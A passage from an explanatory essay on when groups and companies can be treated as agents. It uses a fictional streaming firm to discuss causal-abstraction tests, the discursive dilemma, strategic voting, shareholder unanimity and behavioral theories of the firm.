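Even members who want exactly the same thing may not form a collective agent. In another of their examples, two people each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two people who each respond to what the other is doing can keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model then has two stable outcomes and the simple model has one, so they don't match. They do match if each person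 chooses assuming the other will adapt. Two departments at Tarn could likewise both want revenue and still not behave like one agent that wants it. By contrast, the method in *Discovering Agents* wrongly attributes the decisions of a human and a robot who share a utility function to one agent.

### How an actor and a critic can pursue reward

A group can also have an objective that none of its members has. For example, an actor-critic system is a reinforcement learning program with two parts. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims only to choose the action that the critic rates highest.

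Suppose that the actor can choose action 0 or action 1, which lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, and otherwise to state 0. The system receives a reward with probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 0. An accurate critic gives these forecasts:

- action 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
- action 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The actor chooses action 1. If an experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the forecasts become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. An agent that maximized reward directly would also choose action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for any probabilities, and that a model with one reward-maximizing agent is a strong abstraction of the pair. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested the one-agent model, but had not shown why it was valid. They had also warned that a plausible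 but mistaken diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world.

A company could be organized in the same way. Tarn might pay an analyst for accurate forecasts of advertising revenue and tell an editor to promote whatever the analyst rates highest. Neither has to care about revenue, and replacing the editor with another obedient one would change nothing. But the one-agent model contains no critic, so it cannot represent interventions on the analyst, who plays that role here. If an advertiser bribed the analyst to inflate some forecasts, the editor would follow them, and anyone who modeled Tarn as a single revenue-seeker would mispredict the rankings.

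### Five countries vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the one-agent description works under different voting rules. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce a for individual citizens, as a tax or a persuasive campaign might. In the detailed model, the result is a Nash equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own vote.

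The simple model has five agents, one for each country, with utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives each country's choice:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that the interventions changed A/B but not D/B. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to translate the changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country, and tested it on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels that would occur with no intervention. The table gives the average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

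| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their whole utility functions, and the country chooses the pollution level that maximizes their total utility. Payments make it in each citizen's interest to report honestly. The sum of functions of the form aq − bq² − dQ² has the same form, with coefficients A, B and D equal to the sums of the citizens' a's, b's and d's. So each country is exactly the agent that the simple model describes, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect estimates of A/B. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unrealistic and use it as a simple benchmark.

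Under median voting, each country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. As long as the same citizen remains the median, the country acts as that citizen would want, and that citizen's utility has the form the simple model assumes. But a tax can shift the median to a citizen who weighs global pollution differently, which changes D/B. The simple model holds D/B fixed, so this shift probably explains part of the extra error. The error stays small, presumably because the new median citizen is similar to the old one.

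The random dictator rule picks one citizen from each country and lets that person decide. In any single vote, the country behaves exactly like one agent, the dictator. But the next vote has a different dictator, who can't be predicted from the interventions. Even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules, so most of the error comes from the random choice of dictator. A model with exactly the right probabilities would have scored badly too, because this test scores individual votes, while the formal definition of an abstraction compares probabilities.

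Someone who knew which five citizens had been drawn could predict the pollution levels exactly. This supports the philosophical argument in *Explaining collective agency* against treating collective agents as black boxes and judging them only from the outside. The paper defends an approach that considers what individual members believe and intend.

The 95.0% figure is also weaker evidence for agency than it looks. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, the equations above imply that each country's pollution is a constant plus or minus fixed multiples of the average tax in each of the five countries. An ordinary linear regression could learn that formula without modeling agents, and should predict at least as well. The agent model beat a baseline that ignores the taxes, but that does not show it would beat a regression that uses them. Its advantage would be in answering questions that the tax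 data do not cover, such as how one country would react if a treaty fixed its neighbor's pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues mention such questions as a use for their approach, but the test changed only citizens' preferences.

### What the modeler has to choose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a frame of reference. On the account they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a choice by the observer. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, unless the observer has some principle that excludes such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself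 has to change. For Tarn, the observer would have to decide whether the company's boundary includes the outside agencies that sell its advertising. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

Kenton and colleagues had already made this point about the choice of variables. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. A modeler who includes all three variables will find that the blueprint is a decision whose objective is correct readings. If the modeler leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. If the modeler leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint's objective becomes a certain kind of thermometer. In general, if a model omits the variable an agent really values, the method will label that variable's direct causes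 as the objective. An outsider who could see Tarn's watch time but not its revenue might therefore conclude that Tarn pursues watch time, even if it valued watch time only for the revenue it brought in.

Some answers are still better than others. One participant in the discussion below Hammond and colleagues' introduction points out that observers who agree on the variables, and on how to measure and set each one, should get the same results. If one observer finds that Tarn pursues watch time and another finds that it pursues revenue, they can check whether one of them left something out.

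The translation between models leaves the modeler even more freedom. Jørgensen and colleagues place no general restriction on this translation, ω, because they think the right restrictions depend on the context. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to language models with random, untrained weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a similar result and whether requiring the translation to be "natural" could exclude contrived cases. These results do not concern groups of people, but an analyst who is free to redescribe each of Tarn's actions could probably fit almost any objective to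 Tarn. Testing the translation on new interventions, as Jørgensen and colleagues did, gives some protection against this.

Nobody can intervene on a real company as freely as these methods require. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and objectives if, among other things, every agent always responds optimally and the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Strictly speaking, measuring a mechanism would also take infinitely many repetitions after the agents had finished learning. An outsider studying Tarn has to rely on occasional events, such as a new tax or a fall in advertising prices, and several things usually change at once. Jørgensen and colleagues' models also describe equilibria but not how they are reached, so they do not cover the month when Tarn was still recommending rain.

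Tarn's own engineers could run many more experiments on the ranking program. But an experiment the sales director never hears about can only show how the program and its viewers respond. To learn how the company responds, the engineers would have to let the staff find out about the change and give them time to react.

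## How voting and deliberation give a group its own judgments

When advertising prices change, Tarn's staff have to meet and turn several opinions into one decision. Realists about group agency think a group can acquire its own beliefs and aims at this step. Their main argument begins with a problem in majority voting.

### Consistent members, inconsistent majorities

Suppose a committee of three decides whether Tarn should promote mathematics lectures. The members have agreed to do so if and only if viewers want more lectures (p) and advertisers will pay well to appear beside them (q). Ann believes both claims. Ben thinks viewers want more lectures but advertisers won't pay well. Cal thinks advertisers will pay well but viewers don't want more lectures.

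| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | true | true | true |
| Ben | true | false | false |
| Cal | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each member's views are consistent, but if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts p, accepts q and denies "p and q". This can happen because only Ann belongs to both the majority for p (Ann and Ben) and the majority for q (Ann and Cal). Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Philip Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that discusses connected questions.

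The pattern is not rare. If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on p and q, independently of the others, it occurs in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. In a very large group the figure approaches 25%, because p and q both win majorities about a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the members accept both. These figures are only a rough guide, since colleagues who share evidence will agree more often than independent members would.

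A group can't avoid the problem by considering connected questions separately. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes bear on that decision. Any group that pursues a purpose over time builds up a record of connected decisions like these.

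### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. They considered every rule that takes the members' judgments and returns a set of judgments for the group. The group's judgments should be complete, so that for every proposition under discussion it accepts either the proposition or its negation. They should be consistent, so that it never accepts both. And they should be deductively closed, which means that the group accepts whatever follows from the things it accepts, if that is also under discussion. The rule itself should meet three conditions:

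- Universal domain: it works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it gives everyone's judgments equal weight, so nothing changes if two members swap opinions.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

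The theorem is that no rule can do all of this for a group of two or more people judging p, q, "p and q" and its negation.

The proof for three members follows from the committee's table. Two people accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not (p and q)". Anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support must be treated alike. So the committee has to accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, its judgments are inconsistent, because p and q together contradict "not (p and q)". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But that implies p, which it has not accepted.

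The argument extends to larger odd-numbered groups if members are added in pairs, with one member accepting both p and q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the counts stay equal. In an even-numbered group, members could split evenly on "p and q", and the rule would then have to accept both the proposition and its negation or neither. The proof does not assume majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support or one that always adopts the minority view.

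### Ways out and what they cost

To avoid this problem, a group has to give up one of the requirements. It could give up universal domain and hope that its members' opinions fit a certain pattern. If one can arrange the members from left to right so that the supporters of each proposition all stand on one side of its opponents, majority voting produces no contradiction, at least when the number of members is odd. The majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion may bring the members' opinions closer to this pattern, but not necessarily.

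A group could instead give up anonymity and let one person decide, or give up completeness and accept only propositions with exceptional support. List proved that with k propositions (counting a proposition and its negation as one), a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out contradictions. Tarn's committee has three propositions, so it would need more than two-thirds support, which in a group of three means unanimity. Its members don't all agree on any of the propositions, so the committee would reach no judgment and the lectures would stay where they are.

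List and Pettit saw the most promise in relaxing systematicity, so that some propositions take priority over others. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee votes on p and on q, accepts both, and concludes that it should promote the lectures, though two of its three members think that conclusion is false. In one of their examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim passes by two votes to one, and the procedure commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

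Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on "p and q" and rejects it. This respects the majority on the question that decides what Tarn does, but it leaves the committee without a reason, because rejecting "p and q" requires rejecting at least one of them, and each has majority support. A court can face the same choice of procedure. In a case that Pettit describes, the judges find the defendant liable if they vote on causation and duty separately, but not if they vote directly on liability.

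It may also be unclear which claims are the premises. Someone who has watched three lecture series fail might be surer that promotion would be a mistake than of any explanation for it, and might reason backward from that judgment. If earlier decisions bind later ones, the order of the votes can determine the outcome. A committee that votes on p and q first will accept both and promote the lectures. If it votes against promotion first, it will have to reject whichever of p and q it considers last. Ann, Ben and Cal could therefore reach any of these three positions as a group without any of them changing their minds.

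### Why realists see an agent here

A group that acts on its judgments can't hold many contradictory ones. If it resolves contradictions by a procedure, it will sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. Two committees may also reach different views because they follow different procedures, even if each member of one agrees with a counterpart in the other. So an outsider can't infer a committee's view on a question from its members' views on that question. On this basis, List and Pettit credit group agents with attitudes of their own. Pettit's *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) adds that such groups can make contracts and commitments with others, and that people who want a group to be rational have to give it an identity of its own.

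List and Pettit expect an agent to meet three standards of rationality, which Moen sets out in *Redundant Group Agency* before criticizing their theory. Attitude-to-attitude standards require the agent's beliefs and desires to be consistent with one another. Tarn's committee would fail them if it accepted p and accepted q but denied "p and q". Attitude-to-fact standards require the agent's beliefs to follow the evidence as far as possible, and the committee would fail them if it ignored a clear survey of viewers. Attitude-to-action standards require that somebody can act for the group on its attitudes. The committee would fail these if nobody could change the ranking program after the vote.

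*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a more general argument for realism. If the social sciences can't explain what certain groups do without treating them as agents, we have some reason to think they are agents, just as physicists believe in forces that their explanations require. List's examples include the economic theory of the firm and models of the Cold War in which the United States and the Soviet Union are rational players.

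The weak point is the word "can't". The committee's table shows that the members' opinions alone don't determine the committee's view, but someone who knows both the opinions and the procedure can work out that view without attributing a belief to the committee. List would say that this confuses two levels, because a person's actions also depend on the cerebellum and the muscles, and nobody attributes the actions to them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks dependence on members rules out group agency, but it doesn't show that we need the group level to explain anything.

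Pettit favors a looser method than a fixed procedure. The members vote, look at the combined result, and, if it contains a contradiction, discuss which judgment to give up and vote again. Realists say the members are working out what the group should think, even where that differs from their own views. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sees only bargaining, in which each member uses what they have learned about the others' votes to get the best available outcome.

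### Aims that go in circles

The same difficulty affects what a group wants. Suppose that Tarn's three directors rank three strategies as follows:

- Director 1: subscriptions, then advertising, then schools
- Director 2: advertising, then schools, then subscriptions
- Director 3: schools, then subscriptions, then advertising

Directors 1 and 3 prefer subscriptions to advertising. Directors 1 and 2 prefer advertising to schools. But directors 2 and 3 prefer schools to subscriptions, so the majority's preferences form a circle. An objective is a ranking of outcomes, and here no ranking exists. A function u that represented the majority's preferences would need

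u(subscriptions) > u(advertising) > u(schools) > u(subscriptions),

which is impossible. If each director is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a circle, or about 5.6%.

The board can still choose a strategy, for example by voting between two and then putting the winner against the third. Under this procedure, the last strategy to enter always wins. A chair who wants subscriptions can get them by having the board choose between advertising and schools first. An outsider who sees only the result may conclude that the board wants subscriptions, although a majority prefers schools.

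*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004), a companion to the 2002 paper, compares their theorem with two established results about combining preferences. The most famous result of this kind, Kenneth Arrow's, shows that with three or more options, no method other than dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. A board can avoid circular rankings the same way it avoids contradictory judgments, by giving someone the final decision or restricting what comes to a vote, but its stable objective then comes partly from the chair or the rules.

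### Moen's objection

Everything so far assumes that members vote honestly. Lars Moen objects that the procedures used to keep a group's judgments consistent also give its members reasons to vote dishonestly.

Suppose the committee uses the premise-based procedure, and Ben cares much more about keeping the lectures down than about what the committee thinks of viewers. Ben can see that p and q will both pass, so he votes against p even though he believes it.

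| | Vote on p | Vote on q | Result for "p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | true | true | |
| Ben | false (believes true) | false | |
| Cal | false | true | |
| Committee | false | true | false |

The lectures stay down, as Ben wanted, and the committee is consistent. But it now holds that viewers don't want lectures. If viewers do want them, the committee has a false belief that most of its members don't share, and it may act on that belief, for instance by refusing to make lectures for a subscription service without advertising. Cal could also have blocked the lectures by voting against q, but then the committee would have been wrong about advertisers instead.

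Moen warns of this failure of prediction. Surveys of viewers are a poor guide to what the committee will "believe" about them, and Ben's priorities are a better one.

Moen also describes a three-member political party whose members all know that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose climate policy, so they vote against the scientific claim, and the party denies something that every member believes. This example is less convincing than the committee. The two members' honest votes against the claim that warming would justify the policy are already enough to defeat the policy, so lying about the science gains them nothing unless someone changes sides. Moen calls the lie cheap insurance against that. In a later version, Moen gives the members three factual premises and says that they may deny a claim they all accept if they don't know how the others will vote. A member who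 did know could usually block the policy by misreporting a more debatable premise.

Moen considers whether individuals have the same problem. A person called Linda might deny the evidence on climate because she wants to keep consuming as she does. Moen replies that the party contains smaller agents who know the truth and are lying to it, whereas Linda contains none. That difference is real, but it is odd to rely on it. On Dennett's account, an agent is whatever we can predict well from the outside, and Linda and the party look much the same to an outsider because both say what suits them. An outsider who expected the party to be evasive about climate science would have predicted its behavior fairly well without knowing who its members were.

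### Can groups make honesty pay?

List and Pettit knew that members might vote strategically. The first of two remedies they discuss in their 2011 book, *Group Agency*, is to match the procedure to what members care about. Members who care only about the conclusion have no reason to lie if they vote on it directly, and those who care only about getting the premises right have no reason to lie under the premise-based procedure. But List and Franz Dietrich proved that when propositions are connected, only a dictatorship is safe from manipulation whatever the members' motives, given some basic requirements on the procedure.

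Moen uses the first remedy to argue against the realists. If Ben and Cal care about the conclusion, the committee will reject the lectures under either procedure, though only one of them requires Ben and Cal to vote dishonestly. Moen argues that if they care about the premises, the committee will promote the lectures under either procedure. So the members' preferences determine the outcome, and the procedure that was supposed to give the group its autonomy makes no difference.

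The first half of this argument works for the decision about the lectures, though the committee's recorded beliefs still depend on the procedure. The second half is doubtful. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Moen expects Ben to vote for promotion so that the committee accepts p, which Ben believes. But Ben also thinks q is false, and a vote for promotion commits the committee to q too. If the committee rejects promotion and drops q, it agrees with Ben about both premises. Whether Ben should lie therefore depends on which premise he cares about more and which one he expects the committee to drop.

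The second remedy is to make people want to vote honestly. List and Pettit suggest a culture in which members approve of honesty and disapprove of strategic voting. Moen answers that this would work only if members knew one another's sincere opinions, wanted one another's approval, and got that approval for being honest. The last condition is likely to fail when most of the group benefits from dishonest voting. That seems right for a party set on a particular policy, but less plausible for a hiring panel or a court, whose members often have no stake in the result and have to defend their reasons to colleagues for years.

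Pettit and Frank Jackson also argue that a coarse explanation and a fine one can both be informative about the same event. Moen accepts this in general but thinks the coarse explanation often fails for groups, though nobody has established how often. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from its members' views, and Moen's examples show that dishonesty can cause the difference. How well a committee works as an agent depends on what its members want and what they know about one another, so it has to be assessed case by case.

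### Intentions that exist only in individuals

Other philosophers reject group minds for reasons that don't depend on dishonest voting. John Searle compared people in a park who each run for shelter when it rains with dancers who make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet, where only the dancers are acting together. Searle thought that each dancer has an intention of the form "we are doing this", which does not reduce to separate intentions of the form "I am doing this". But he held that such intentions exist only in individual heads. Kirk Ludwig likewise analyzes statements about what a group did as statements about what its members contributed, often in roles that the others accept, such as spokesperson.

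On this view, "the committee decided to promote the lectures" means that three people voted under a rule whose results they had agreed to accept. Ben can accept a result without believing it, so the discursive dilemma poses no special threat to the individualist view. A change in membership is a harder case for the individualist. If Ann, Ben and Cal all leave and their successors keep to the committee's earlier judgments, it may be easier to predict the next decision from the committee's record than from the little we know about its three new members.

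### Which organizations have judgments of their own

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) begins his account of group agency with flexibility. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they are not a group agent. One could only guess what they would have done had the child been stuck on a crumbling cliff, because that depends on what those particular people would have thought of. A corporation, church or club, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change, and these can stay in place when its personnel change. Its members have to go along with the procedures knowingly, though not necessarily willingly, so on Pettit's account a worker who takes a job to avoid starvation can still be part of a group agent.

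Courts, boards and standing committees fit this account well. They have a known membership, a way to put questions to a vote, and usually a record that others can check for contradictions. But some of them have no judgments of their own. Moen points out that where a dictator or a fixed subgroup decides everything, the group's attitudes are just the attitudes of that person or subgroup, so the realists' argument does not apply. If Tarn's founder controls most of the votes and uses them on every question, the judgments attributed to the board are the founder's.

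At the other extreme, most of Tarn's users might want free access, most might want fewer advertisements, and most might want expensive original programs, even if Tarn could not pay for all three. Nobody has to reconcile these wishes, because the users have no procedure for forming a collective view, and nobody could act on such a view if it existed. Markets also lack such a procedure, so they have only what List calls aggregate attitudes. Moen notes that Pettit, too, considers it a metaphor to call the bond market an agent. If a market does steer toward some outcome, it must do so by another mechanism.

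A whole company lies somewhere in between. Its board may keep its judgments consistent on the few dozen questions it considers each year, while engineers, sales staff and lawyers settle thousands of others without voting or checking their answers against one another. A resolution by Tarn's board to promote the lectures also has no effect until the people who run the ranking program carry it out.

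## How goals pass through a company's coalitions and incentives

A board resolution to promote the lectures has to get past department heads, budgets and pay plans before it reaches Tarn's ranking program. The board also may not have a single goal to hand down. Economics textbooks usually assume that it does, because the board answers to shareholders, who all want the company to be worth as much as possible, but that assumption holds only under particular conditions.

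### When shareholders agree

Shareholders differ in how much risk they can bear, but they will not disagree over a company's risky plans if they can trade a wide enough variety of securities. Satterthwaite (1981), in *On the Scope of the Stockholder Unanimity Theorems*, remarks that the conflict one would otherwise expect looks like a political problem that only a contest for votes could settle.

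Suppose that Tarn can choose between two plans that cost the same, and that advertising will either boom or slump next year. Investors can pay 40 cents today for a dollar they receive only in a boom, or 50 cents for a dollar they receive only in a slump.

| | Income in a boom | Income in a slump | Market value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | $100 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Plan B | $40 million | $60 million | $46 million |

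One owner, who holds 10% of Tarn and also works in advertising, fears a slump and would rather have the income from plan B. This owner should still vote for plan A, which would bring them $10 million in a boom and $2 million in a slump. They could sell $6 million of the boom income for $2.4 million today and buy $4 million of slump income for $2 million. They would then have the income plan B offered, plus $400,000. Every other owner can make similar trades, so they all prefer the plan with the higher market value.

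The argument holds only if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade income in every possible future circumstance, and if Tarn is too small for its choice to affect prices. Hart and Grossman argued in *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies* (1979) that without complete markets, "maximize profit" is not well defined, because no set of prices exists for adding up income from different circumstances. They proposed that a firm should instead maximize the sum of its shareholders' own valuations, weighted by the number of shares each holds.

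Suppose that Tarn is following plan A and has two owners, who can trade nothing but its shares. The first would pay 45 cents today for a dollar in a boom and 25 cents for a dollar in a slump. The second would pay 30 cents and a full dollar. Both value plan A at $50 million. This is no coincidence, since people who can trade an asset freely will do so until they agree on what a little more of it is worth. But Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, explain that owners can disagree about anything the market does not cover, and here plan B is worth $33 million to the first owner and $72 million to the second. If the first owns 60% of Tarn, plan B scores

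0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 72 = 48.6,

so Tarn should keep plan A. If each owns half and their valuations stay the same, plan B scores 52.5 and Tarn should switch. The company's objective can therefore change when shares change hands, even though its opportunities are the same as before.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, proved that shareholders can still agree when markets are incomplete, provided each firm is negligible relative to the whole economy. The result is therefore least helpful for the giant companies that people most often describe as maximizing profit.

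### Customers, employees and bystanders

A shareholder may also be the company's customer or employee. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of a General Motors shareholder who buys cars and may want the company to keep prices low, even if it loses some profit. A shareholder who works there may want higher wages. These conflicts arise even in complete markets if the company is large enough to influence prices or wages. An investor who owns shares in Tarn and in its main rival may not want either to undercut the other.

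Shareholders may also care about harm to other people. Suppose that Tarn would make $100 million if its app kept playing videos all night and $90 million if it stopped at midnight, and that playing all night would do $40 million of harm to viewers. In Hart and Zingales' model, a shareholder who has to vote on this gives the harm a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes to stop at midnight if

90 > 100 − λ × 40,

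which means λ > 0.25. If most votes belong to people who give the harm more than a quarter of its full weight, Tarn will turn down $10 million.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave individuals to spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for corporate gifts to charity, since shareholders can make the same gifts themselves. But when a company's profit is inseparable from the harm it does, shareholders may be unable to use the extra money to undo the harm, just as Tarn's shareholders could not restore the sleep its viewers lost.

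The model also assumes that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. So the same shareholder who votes to stop at midnight would pay full price for shares in a company that already plays videos all night. Hart and Zingales made this assumption because they think many socially minded investors are willing to hold shares in tobacco and gun companies. If they are right, share prices can't be used to infer how shareholders would vote. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) reports that shareholders have become much more active on environmental and social issues, and sometimes push for actions that may lower a company's market value.

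Lawyers disagree about whether the law gives companies an objective. According to *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, most American corporate charters describe the purpose as any lawful activity, without mentioning profit or the good of society. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, stopped supporting the idea of putting shareholders first and called for companies to be run for the benefit of employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well. A 2022 draft summary of the law, which Bainbridge examines in *A Critique of The American Law Institute's Draft Restatement*, defines a corporation's objective as increasing its economic value, for the benefit of shareholders in some states and of shareholders, other groups or both in the rest. In practice, courts defer to informed directors. Bainbridge thinks courts would almost certainly protect a board that cut oil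 production because it expected the cut to be profitable in the long run. So a company's legal purpose rules out few of the things it might do.

A board that wants only to increase market value may have reason not to say so. Hussain (2012), in *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere*, quotes a warning from Michael Jensen, who thought every firm ought to maximize its long-run value. Jensen warned that a company would not achieve this if it told everyone involved that it was the company's sole purpose, because people respond to good relationships and fair treatment. A company that talks only about its community could therefore be pursuing market value as Jensen recommended, or it could mean what it says.

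### Goals as limits

An engineer at Tarn can't look up which ranking change would add most to the company's market value, and instead gets a list of requirements. Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize for research on how organizations make decisions, argued in a 1964 paper that the goal of an organizational decision is the whole set of constraints it has to satisfy. Profit is one of these constraints. As TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* summarizes the idea, a firm has to earn at least some critical level of profit, and then it gives priority to other goals.

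Suppose that Tarn's engineers need a change that raises revenue by at least 1%, causes fewer than 100 complaints a day and is ready by March. The first proposal they look at would raise revenue by 2% and cause 80 complaints, so they adopt it and stop looking. The next proposal in the pile would have raised revenue by 6% and caused 90 complaints. Someone who assumed that Tarn maximizes revenue would have predicted the wrong choice, but someone who knew the requirements and the order of the pile would have predicted the right one. If the sales director had set the minimum at 5%, the engineers would have kept looking.

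Simon called this satisficing, and *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) describes it as an alternative to maximizing. Jensen and Meckling thought the word had misled people. Reading proposals takes time, so the engineers may be maximizing once the cost of gathering information and making decisions is counted. That could be true, but it is informative only if someone estimates the cost before seeing where the engineers stop. A better test is when the company looks for improvements. A maximizer looks whenever it expects the gain to exceed the cost, while a satisficer looks mainly after it misses a target. If Tarn experiments with new kinds of advertisement only after bad quarters, even though they would have been just as profitable after good ones, satisficing is the better description.

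Richard Cyert and James March developed this approach in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which describes a firm as a coalition of people with conflicting aims who need not agree on how to rank those aims. The firm attends to the aims one at a time. In January, Tarn's sales staff miss their target, so the engineers add more advertisements. By April, complaints have passed the customer service team's limit, so the engineers remove some of the advertisements, and in July the sales staff miss their target again.

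Tarn goes back and forth between pursuing revenue and viewer satisfaction because each team notices only its own shortfall. If Tarn were maximizing a fixed mixture of the two, we would expect it to find the best compromise and stay there. *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) adds that variations in slack, meaning resources beyond what a firm needs to keep going, help to regulate how the firm searches for alternatives. Slack also makes it easier to put off conflicts. When money is plentiful, Tarn can satisfy the sales staff by hiring more of them, without showing viewers more advertisements.

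### Decisions made by coincidence

People in some organizations don't know what they want until a decision comes up. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, call these organizations "organized anarchies" and base their model mainly on studies of universities. The members have vague and inconsistent preferences, don't understand how the organization gets its results, and join or leave decisions as their time allows. A meeting about one subject becomes a garbage can into which they throw whatever problems and solutions they have. The solution may come before the problem, so a manager at Tarn who has just licensed speech-recognition software might go from meeting to meeting looking for something it could fix.

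Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten decisions and twenty problems. Completing a decision takes the total effort required by the problems attached to it. In each period, every decision maker and problem moves to whichever available decision seems closest to completion.

Suppose Tarn is setting next year's budget for lectures, and two problems, a copyright dispute and a shortage of presenters, have become attached to the decision. Each problem requires 3.3 units of effort, which is the simulation's figure for a heavily loaded organization, and the staff have put in 3 of the 6.6 units required. Then a decision about redesigning the app comes up with no problems attached, and both problems move there. Nothing now holds up the budget, so it passes immediately, with neither problem solved.

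An outsider who asked what objective this budget served would probably get an answer, because on this account people also work out their goals as they act. The date of the redesign would have been more useful than that answer for predicting when the budget passed. Cohen and colleagues claim only that organized anarchy describes part of what almost any organization does, part of the time. It should be a much better fit for a mission statement that forty people discuss than for an advertising rate that one person sets every morning.

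### Contracts and orders

Jensen and Meckling drew a more radical conclusion from the conflicts inside companies. They argued that a firm's "behavior" is like a market's because both result from many people's conflicting aims coming into balance. People seldom treat the wheat market as a person with intentions, and Jensen and Meckling thought it was just as wrong to treat a firm as one. They also saw little sense in distinguishing what is inside the firm from what is outside it, since a company like Tarn has contractual relations with its engineers, advertisers and viewers alike.

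Their theory helps explain why a goal weakens as it moves down a company. Whenever one person acts on behalf of another, the two may want different things. Both can spend money to limit the resulting loss, the person in charge on supervision and the other on guarantees of good behavior, but some loss usually remains. Suppose Tarn's sales director wastes $200,000 a year on lavish dinners, and an auditor who could prevent this would cost $300,000. Owners who care only about money will put up with the dinners. Similar losses arise between the director and the sales managers, and between the managers and their staff. So a company can fall well short of its highest possible profit even if its owners want only profit and supervise it as well as they can afford to.

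But the comparison with a market goes too far. Tarn's board can order the engineers to promote the lectures and replace anyone who refuses, a power nobody has over the world's wheat farmers. Simon objected that economic theories of this kind leave out authority, coordination and identification, which is people's tendency to adopt their organization's aims as their own. He thought the profit motive affects people inside large organizations only indirectly, but that these organizations are often highly effective anyway.

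Morrison and Mota, in *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, take nearly the opposite view to Jensen and Meckling. They argue that an organization's purpose is to sustain a "corporate mind", a long-lived set of beliefs and intentions. Investors in an airport that will take 40 years to build can't rely on one person's intention to finish it, but they may be able to rely on an organization's. A doctor who disagrees with a hospital's policy on birth control can still follow it at work. Morrison and Mota are describing an ideal type, though, and they acknowledge that people like the doctor need some inducement to follow the policy. In many companies, pay is part of that inducement.

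### What happens to work that nobody measures

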